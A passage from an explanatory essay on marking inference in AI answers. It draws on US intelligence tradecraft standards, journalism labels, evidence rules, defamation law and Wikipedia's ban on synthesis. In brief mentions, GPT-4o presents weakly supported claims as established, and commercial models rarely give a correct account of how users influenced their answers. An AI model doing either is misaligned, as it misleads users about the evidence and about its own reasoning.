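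A provenance label would mark the judgment as "inferred from Sources A and B" but leave out the assumptions, which a careful reader would most want to see. In other ways the directive is looser than a labeling policy. It doesn't prescribe a mark for each sentence, so analysts can signal a judgment with a phrase such as "we assess". It also has no equivalent of "model knowledge". Instead, an analyst's understanding of the topic counts toward confidence in a judgment.

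The second standard covers uncertainty and gives each term for likelihood a numerical range.

| Likelihood | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

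Likelihood refers to an event, while confidence refers to the basis for the judgment. An analyst might think it very likely that the ferry ran, but have only moderate confidence in that judgment because the only evidence is a timetable. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

These terms carry more information than "inferred", which covers everything from a near certainty to a guess, but they aren't always precise enough to decide whether to act. In the ten-statement example, acting on a statement is worthwhile above 83% if the loss from an error is 5, and above 67% if the loss is 2. The first threshold falls within the range for "very likely" and the second within the range for "likely".

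Under the first standard, analysts should identify their sources and describe how good those sources are. A companion directive on sourcing, ICD 206, governs these *source descriptors*, which can cover a source's access to the facts, motives, possible bias and age. ODNI also encourages a *source summary statement*, in which analysts assess the evidence as a whole and explain which sources matter most to the main judgments. A descriptor for Source B might read "undated timetable from the ferry company; shows planned service, not actual sailings". The label "quoted" wouldn't indicate the source's quality, because it would be equally correct for a timetable, a captain's log or a rumor.

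ODNI first issued ICD 203 in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) dates one amendment to December 2022. That amendment changed the role of the official who hears complaints about bias and political pressure. Another requires annual training for analysts. Neither changed the nine standards. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed both ICD 203 and ICD 206 in April 2026.

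### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

The standards grew out of two failures, the September 11 attacks and an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. The estimate, a joint assessment by the agencies, stated that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no such weapons.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) recounts some of what the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about the evidence. An informant known as Curve Ball was arguably the most important source for the mobile plants. Only one US intelligence official had met him, and that official warned the CIA about his credibility. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, but they owed somebody "a sentence or two of warning".

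Using what officials knew before the invasion, a marked version of the claim might have read:

> **Information:** An informant describes mobile plants that make biological weapons. The only US intelligence official who has met him doubts his credibility.
>
> **Assumption:** The informant is truthfully describing what he knows.
>
> **Judgment:** Iraq may have mobile biological weapons plants. If the informant is unreliable, the case for this is much weaker.

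The statement "Iraq has mobile plants" leaves out all of this. The estimate also used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports "properly distinguish between underlying intelligence and the assumptions and judgments of analysts". ODNI turned this and the law's other requirements into the first version of ICD 203.

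Britain's Chilcot Inquiry into the war made a similar recommendation. Marcoci and colleagues quote its advice that analysts avoid "unwittingly crossing the line from supposition to certainty", including by constantly repeating received wisdom. GPT-4o made the same mistake in the test described earlier, when it presented weak claims as established because several web pages repeated them.

### Why the profession allows inference

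After Iraq, ODNI asked analysts for their own judgments, not only for what their sources stated. Under the eighth standard, analysts should present every judgment that would be useful, including difficult ones that could turn out to be wrong. A report that only quoted sources would often violate that standard.

Intelligence analysts must mark their judgments because their readers often ask questions that evidence alone can't settle, such as what a foreign leader intends or what will happen next year. An intercepted message may reveal a plan, but it can't establish that anyone will carry it out. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a service to which decision makers delegate both their senses and their "sense-making". A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations and has no time to work through the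 raw reports.

This argument for allowing inference is weaker when a quotation can answer the question, such as a question about a rule in a staff handbook. The analyst is more like a research agent that has to draw a conclusion from many pages.

### How consistently people apply the standards

ODNI evaluators score finished reports against the standards, usually from "poor" to "excellent". Marcoci and colleagues tested whether different people give the same report similar scores. They recruited postgraduate students who had experience with marking schemes but not with intelligence work, and gave them reports on invented problems that resembled real intelligence questions. The students scored the reports using a slightly simplified version of ODNI's scoring guide, with eight criteria.

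In the first experiment, the students only read the guide and asked general questions. In the second, different students also spent 45 minutes scoring a practice report in small groups and agreeing on the result. The researchers measured consistency with the *intraclass correlation*, which is near 0 when raters agree no better than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Measure | Without practice | With practice |
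|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 36 |
| Reports | 27 | 13 |
| Consistency with three raters per report | 0.294 | 0.612 |
| Average gap between two raters' scores, out of 24 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Correlation with experienced evaluators' scores | 0.293 | 0.614 |

By the usual conventions, consistency rose from poor to good. The improvement is less certain than it looks, because the samples were small and the margins of error overlap widely. For the second experiment, the researchers also chose the 13 reports that raters had disagreed about most in the first, so some improvement was likely by chance alone.

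The gains came from four criteria: uncertainty, alternative explanations, implications and visual material. The criterion closest to a provenance label, separating information from assumptions and judgments, was not among them. This fits the difficulty annotators had in telling paraphrase from inference in AI-written text.

In a larger follow-up, members of the same team and others had 15 people score 64 reports after two hours of training. The table shows how consistency improved as they averaged more people's scores.

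| Raters per report | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

A single trained rater is therefore a poor judge of whether a report meets the standards, while three are acceptable. ODNI's own procedure is close to this, with two evaluators who score a report independently and discuss their scores, and a third who checks the result. Anyone auditing an AI system's labels by hand should probably also have several people check each answer.

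Some of the 15 raters complained that the scoring guide rewarded the appearance of good practice. A report could earn credit for putting information and judgments under separate headings even if it sorted them badly. Training a model to produce labels that satisfy a scoring guide could cause the same problem.

### Compliance, accuracy and decisions

A consistent score doesn't show that a report is right. Marcoci and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Their experiments tested only the first two. The evidence for the second is fairly weak, because the benchmark for good reasoning was the opinion of the experienced evaluators, who came from the group testing the online platform on which the reports were written.

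The third assumption remains the largest gap. Marcoci and colleagues quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who wrote that the intelligence community had "tacitly placed a massive institutional bet" on it. Thomas Fingar, who supervised the development of ICD 203, said that data on thousands of reports showed the agencies were improving. But the annual reviews scored reports against the standards, so higher scores would show better compliance but not necessarily better predictions.

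The marked version of the Iraq claim, for example, would have scored well for separating information from judgment, even though the plants didn't exist. It would still have been a better report, because readers could have seen how much depended on one doubtful informant. But it might not have changed any decision. The CIA official's reply suggests that some people expected the war to go ahead whatever the evidence, and several scholars blame policymakers more than analysts for the failure.

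Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, separately considers whether a report met the standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. He considers none of these tests perfect. It's also hard to compare reports from before and after the reform, since critics argue that analysts already followed most of the standards before 2004. The National Intelligence University (2024) describes the standards as raising "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling", and says that supporters and many critics agree they improved on what came before.

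The rater studies can't show whether policymakers notice the distinction between information and judgment. The raters had time to read each report closely and a guide with instructions to look for the distinction, whereas an official may skim a page between meetings. Reports may also omit some of what readers need to make the distinction. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article, argues that finished reports mostly leave out the alternatives analysts considered and the biases they weighed.

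### What surrounds the labels

An intelligence agency's duties continue after it finishes a report. ODNI requires each agency to evaluate its reports, train its analysts every year and name someone to handle analysts' concerns about the standards. McMahon, an intelligence analyst, argues that a human must remain accountable for any assessment that AI helps to produce, and must be able to explain the reasoning and evidence behind it. A policymaker can then ask the analyst what a judgment rested on. A chatbot user can ask the same question, but the commercial models tested in October 2026 rarely produced a correct account of how the user had influenced their answers.

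These safeguards can lapse. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) found that several US military intelligence organizations had not trained new analysts on ICD 203 during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of them, Cyber Command, also had no internal program for reviewing its reports.

The training requirement covers the people who write reports, not the officials who read them. Officials who read reports regularly may still learn what "very likely" means and which analysts tend to be right. Someone who sees the label "inferred" for the first time in a chatbot's answer lacks that experience.

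### AI-written analysis

McMahon set out what an AI tool would have to do to meet the third standard. For example, a surveillance team might report that a suspected spy drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. If the tool writes that the suspect drove "evasively", it replaces an observation with a judgment. McMahon wants the tool to give the observed facts first, quoting any exact language it takes from a report. It could then suggest that the suspect was trying to escape surveillance, citing a source that describes such behavior. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusion.

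He proposed testing tools this way but reported no results. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) had already adapted the nine standards into a scorecard for AI systems, with scores from 0 to 3. More recently, in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit listed how to verify that language models comply with ICD 203 as a research topic.

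The closest published evidence comes from work on cyberattacks. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation in which models produced structured drafts when sorting and searching for information. But when the task was to work out who was behind a complex attack, which depends heavily on inference, none wrote reports that analysts would accept. The survey also criticizes the field for treating drafted reports as verified intelligence.

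Agencies are adopting AI anyway. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

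The CIA also plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" that compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). To check the third standard, such a tool would have to detect when an analyst writes that a driver acted "evasively" but the surveillance team recorded only that the driver ran red lights.

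## Opinion and inference in journalism, law and Wikipedia

Other professions would also be careful with the word "evasively". A newspaper could print it by attributing it to the surveillance team. A team member who watched the car could probably use it in court. A Wikipedia editor working from a published log of the car's movements couldn't put it in an article unless a source had already used it.

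### Attribution and commentary in journalism

Under the Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics* (2014), a voluntary American code, journalists should "label advocacy and commentary", always attribute, and provide access to source material when relevant. They should also identify their sources clearly and explain why they granted a source anonymity, according to iMediaEthics' *New Ethics Code for U.S. Society of Professional Journalists*.

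These rules cover other people's claims and the journalist's own views, but an inference can be neither. A reporter who works out from two documents that a ferry ran on 5 March isn't giving an opinion, and has no source to attribute the conclusion to. Britain's Editors' Code of Practice comes closer to covering this case because it requires newspapers to distinguish between "comment, conjecture and fact". The Independent Press Standards Organisation can order a correction if they don't. The reporter's conclusion might count as conjecture, but an editor who found the reasoning sound could print it as fact.

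Attribution is easier to check because phrases such as "according to" mark it. Still, Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, found that only two of 13 models reached 80% accuracy at identifying attributed statements. The test used 43 news articles in which trained students had marked 645 attributions. No model scored above 56% at finding the text that explained why the reporter had included a source, such as a statement that the person had witnessed the event. Readers need that explanation to judge the claim, but it can appear anywhere in the article. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

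### Whether readers notice the labels

Many newspapers don't label their articles by type. The American Press Institute describes a 2017 study by the Duke Reporters' Lab in which only 20 of 49 publications did, and 16 of those labeled only articles in their opinion sections. Only the other four could have labeled a news article "analysis", the usual term for a reporter's own interpretation.

Readers often miss existing labels. The Center for Media Engagement, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, compared stories that had no label, a label above the text, or a label within the text that also defined the term. *Story labels alone won't restore trust* (Manafy, 2019) gives the results. The last column of the table is the remainder.

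| Label on the story | Remembered correctly | Couldn't remember | Remembered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 63% | 12% |
| Above the story | 24% | 58% | 18% |
| Inside the story, with a definition | 66% | 24% | 10% |

Labels above the story were almost useless. Participants who saw a label identified it correctly about as often as those who saw no label correctly recalled that there was none. Most participants thought the article was labeled "news", so readers who miss an opinion label may take the piece for reporting.

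The labels with definitions did much better, but they also appeared in a different place, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Position alone could matter a great deal. *Where readers look, and what they miss* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which most people who opened a news story online never looked at anything above the start of the text or the main image.

None of the labels changed how much people trusted the story. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports the same pattern from two online experiments, probably including this one. Labels did affect credibility in *The Effects of Opinion Labels on News Source Credibility Online* (Otis, 2022). In the first experiment, 389 people saw a feed of story previews from one outlet, and labeling the opinion pieces made the outlet seem more credible. In the second, 275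 people saw previews from several outlets, and making the labels more prominent had no effect. An outlet that separates news from opinion may deserve more credibility, but these results don't show whether people read the opinion pieces more critically.

The recall figures matter for the ten-statement calculation. At a loss of 5, labeling was better than leaving the inferences out only if more than 29% of readers checked them. If readers of AI answers notice labels as often as these people remembered them, labeling would be worse at the 24% rate even if everyone who noticed a label checked the statement. At the 66% rate, it would be better if more than about 43% of those who noticed also checked. Labels on individual sentences should be easier to notice because they are inside the text, though readers could start to ignore them if a page is full of them.

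### Telling factual statements from opinions

Readers also have to understand what a label means. Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) tested whether 5,035 US adults could tell factual statements from opinions without labels. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was true, and as an opinion if it depended on values and beliefs. The five factual statements included "President Barack Obama was born in the United States", and the five opinions included "Democracy is the greatest form of government".

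Most people sorted at least three of the five statements correctly in each set, but someone who guessed would do that half the time. The average score across all ten was 69.3%. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it for about 39% of the statements. In another part of the survey, attributing a statement to a news outlet had little effect on how people classified it.

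*Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) analyzed a 2019 survey of roughly 2,500 people that repeated these ten statements and added two more. Nearly half the participants (45.7%) did no better than chance. They did worst on the claim that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old, which only 26% recognized as a factual statement. The claim is false, but it counts as factual because evidence can settle it. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people saw it as a mistaken view that others are entitled to hold. In the Pew survey too, people who called a factual statement an opinion usually disagreed with it.

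Partisanship also affected the answers. In Pew's survey, 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans classified a statement in favor of a $15 minimum wage as factual. Mettler and Mondak found that people with more education and political knowledge guessed less but made nearly as many partisan errors.

Readers could misunderstand "inferred" in the same way. The ferry either ran on 5 March or it didn't, so the conclusion is a factual statement by Pew's definition. A reader who takes "inferred" to mean "the model's opinion" may accept or reject the conclusion according to taste, when they should check the timetable.

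### What witnesses may infer

American courts use "opinion" in a much wider sense. Rule 701 of the Federal Rules of Evidence referred to both opinions and inferences until 2011, when the drafting committee deleted "inference". According to the official notes to *Rule 701. Opinion Testimony by Lay Witnesses*, the committee did so because "opinion" already covered inferences and courts had never based a decision on the difference. The conclusion about the ferry would therefore be an opinion in court.

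Three of the Federal Rules of Evidence determine who can give an opinion in US federal courts. Rule 602 restricts ordinary witnesses to matters they know about personally. Rule 701 lets them give an opinion if it rests on what they perceived, helps the jury and doesn't require specialized knowledge. Rule 702 lets qualified experts give opinions based on specialized knowledge. The US House of Representatives publishes the text of the rules with amendments up to December 2024.

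| Testimony | Would the rules permit it? |
|---|---|
| "The bridge was closed", from someone who saw the barriers | Yes, from personal knowledge |
| "He was acting suspiciously", from an officer who watched him | Yes, as an ordinary opinion |
| "It looked like blood", from someone familiar with blood | Yes, as an ordinary opinion |
| "Bruises around the eyes are a sign of skull trauma" | Only from an expert |
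| "The ferry must have run", from someone who saw only the closed bridge | No, because the witness didn't see the ferry |

The last case resembles one in a legal textbook's chapter on the *Opinion Rule*, where a witness who was out of the room later infers that someone struck a blow. She can describe what she saw when she returned, and the jurors can draw the conclusion themselves. The law therefore excludes an ordinary witness's inference about an event she didn't perceive but keeps its premises, much as a quote-only answer does.

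The committee relied on lawyers' incentives rather than an exact line between fact and opinion, which a century of litigation over another legal rule had shown to be practically impossible to draw. A lawyer will usually ask a witness for details because "the detailed account carries more conviction than the broad assertion", and the opposing lawyer can attack a vague account.

The limit on specialized knowledge applies to each part of the testimony rather than to the witness. In one case from the notes, police officers could testify as ordinary witnesses that a defendant had acted suspiciously, but the rules for experts applied when they used their long experience to explain that his words were code for drug quantities and prices. A model's answer can likewise contain one inference that any reader could check and another that only a specialist could.

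Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party must show four things before its expert testifies: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the judge must find each of these more likely than not. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) describes the six years of committee work that led to this change. A label has no such threshold, so a model can write "inferred" next to a conclusion that has almost no support.

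Rule 705 allows experts to state an opinion before giving the facts behind it, though the opposing lawyer can demand those facts in cross-examination. Under Rule 703, if an expert relied on material that would otherwise be inadmissible, such as a secondhand report, the party offering the opinion can disclose that material to the jury only if its value in judging the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. The concern is that jurors might treat the report as evidence in itself.

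Courts have not settled how to treat evidence when a machine makes the inference and no expert testifies. A proposed Rule 707, quoted in Law360, would have held such evidence to the four requirements for experts. In May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any such rule at least three years away. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes widespread concern about the proposal's scope, which the American Association for Justice, among others, considered too broad.

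### "In my opinion" and defamation

In American defamation law, liability for an opinion can depend on whether the author states the facts behind it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American law, gives two examples. In the first, a man writes that his neighbor must be an alcoholic. He could be liable, because a jury could find he was implying that he knew facts that would justify the claim. In the second, he writes that he has seen the neighbor only twice in six months, both times sitting in his backyard with a drink in his hand, and that he must be an alcoholic. He isn't liable, because readers can see all the evidence for his conclusion and how weak it is.

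Both letters introduce the same conclusion with "I think." Stating the facts makes the difference, because readers will otherwise assume that the writer knows more.

The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co* (1990). Michael Milkovich coached an Ohio high school wrestling team that was involved in a brawl at a match. He later testified at a court hearing about the team's punishment. The sports columnist Theodore Diadiun wrote that anyone who had attended the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich lied at the hearing (quoted in Quimbee's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*). Ohio's courts treated the column as protected opinion, partly because it ran on the sports page under the heading "TD Says".

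The US Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It reasoned that changing "Jones is a liar" to "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" doesn't remove the factual claim. A court could use evidence to settle whether Milkovich had lied under oath, for example by comparing his testimony on different occasions. The justices ruled only that the newspaper couldn't avoid that question by calling the column opinion, and didn't decide whether he had lied.

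They also warned that a statement can imply something false even when its author discloses the facts behind it, if those facts are wrong or incomplete or the author draws the wrong conclusion from them. Justice Brennan agreed with most of these principles but dissented because he thought the column made it clear where Diadiun stopped stating facts and started guessing, so no reasonable reader would have taken the accusation as fact.

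The ruling changed less in practice than it first seemed to. Parker (2009), in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*, quotes two legal writers who found that most later courts applied the same standard as before and reached the result they probably would have reached anyway.

In England and Wales, section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013 makes disclosure a formal condition. A defendant who relies on the defense of honest opinion must show that:

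1. the statement was an opinion;
2. it indicated the basis of the opinion, "whether in general or specific terms"; and
3. an honest person could have held the opinion on the basis of any fact that existed at the time, or of certain earlier statements that the law protects.

The defense fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't actually hold the opinion.

"In my opinion, Jones is a liar" would fail the second condition if nothing around it indicated why. "Judging by his evidence on Tuesday, Jones is a liar" would probably pass, even though it doesn't tell readers what Jones said. The condition is based on *Spiller v Joseph* (2010), in which the UK Supreme Court dropped an older requirement that readers be able to judge the comment for themselves. The third condition also favors authors, because a fact they didn't mention can justify the opinion.

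A label such as "inferred from Sources A and B" gives about as much detail as English law requires. It is more useful than the sentence about Jones if the reader can open both sources, and otherwise about as useful.

### Wikipedia's ban on synthesis

Wikipedia forbids editors' own inferences instead of labeling them. Its policy against original research requires that a reliable published source exist for everything in an article. It also forbids *synthesis*, which means combining sources "to state or imply a conclusion" that none of them states. The ban also covers combining different parts of a single source, so the conclusion about the ferry would still be forbidden if both facts appeared in one document.

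The policy illustrates the rule with two facts about the United Nations. Its stated aim is to maintain international peace and security, and there have been 160 wars since its creation. Joining these facts with "but" implies that the UN has failed, while joining them with "and" and writing "only 160 wars" implies that it has succeeded. Both versions break the rule unless a source draws the same conclusion, even though every fact has a source.

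The rule is stricter in this respect than a quote-only policy, which allows suggestive pairings of accurate quotations. But Wikipedia also encourages editors to restate sources in their own words, which a quote-only policy would forbid.

A longer example in the policy involves an argument that could well be correct. A writer called Smith accuses Jones of plagiarism for copying references from another author's book, and Jones replies that this is accepted practice. An editor then consults a Harvard manual on citing sources, finds that its definition of plagiarism doesn't cover what Jones did, and adds this to the article. Under the policy, the addition is original research because no source has applied the manual to this dispute, even though the manual does contain the definition and readers can follow the reasoning.

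The exceptions cover steps that other editors can easily verify. Editors may make routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out someone's age, if they agree that the result is correct and reflects the sources meaningfully. An editor could write that the bridge was closed for seven days, but not that the ferry ran on 5 March. Faithful translations are also acceptable. For primary sources, such as historical documents, the policy allows only descriptions that an educated person could verify without specialized knowledge. This limit is close to the one Rule 701 places on ordinary witnesses.

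The ban suits Wikipedia because most of its editors use pseudonyms and nobody verifies their qualifications. Wikipedia can't question an expert about training and methods as a court can, so even a real expert has to cite a published source. Other editors then only need to compare the article with that source, without judging the contributor's ability to reason.

Like an unnamed Wikipedia editor, a language model has no professional reputation to lose, and its fluent writing is a poor guide to whether its reasoning is sound. But Wikipedia loses little by banning inference, because someone else usually publishes the important conclusions about the subjects it covers. Nobody will publish an article applying a particular staff handbook to one employee's leave, so if the model isn't allowed to draw that conclusion, the employee has to do it alone.

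### Whether a label needs its premises

| Setting | Who may infer | What the author must disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Reporters and columnists | Their sources, and which pieces are commentary | Editors, then readers and sometimes a regulator |
| Trial, ordinary witness | Someone who perceived the events | What they perceived, if asked | The opposing lawyer, judge and jury |
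| Trial, expert | Someone with relevant expertise | The facts and methods, if asked | The same people |
| Defamation, England and Wales | Anyone | The basis, at least in general terms | A court, if someone sues |
| Wikipedia | Authors of published sources, but not editors | A source for the conclusion itself | Other editors and readers |

Only expert witnesses can state a conclusion and leave the premises for later, and they face an opponent with the time and motive to demand them. A chatbot's user has no such opponent to question the model, and the model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, so the model should state its premises with its conclusion.

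Readers who see a bare "inferred" may assume that the author has good grounds, as with the first letter about the neighbor. "Inferred from two sightings in six months" shows them how little evidence there is. The word is also ambiguous, because it can suggest either doubt or a step of reasoning. In another example from the textbook chapter on opinion, a witness to a bank robbery testifies, "In my opinion, I believe that the defendant was the robber". She saw the robber, so she is expressing doubt about what she saw. Naming the premises makes it clear that the model is describing a step of reasoning.

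Some of those premises won't be in the documents. Inferring a skull injury from a patient's bruises, for example, requires medical knowledge that connects them. If a model's documents contain only the observation about bruises, citing them alone leaves out the medical knowledge, which a reader without medical training can't supply. The label should then be something like "inferred from the nurse's note, using general medical knowledge about bruising". This combines two of the four provenance labels and shows that an expert needs to check the conclusion.

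Showing premises doesn't protect readers from a misleading selection of premises, as the UN example shows, and long lists of evidence would make answers slow to read. For most inferences, a short phrase in the sentence should be enough. "The ferry probably ran on 5 March, since the bridge was closed and the timetable has it running on such days" gives both premises and shows that one of them is only a timetable. The premises also stay with the claim if the traveler copies the sentence into an email.
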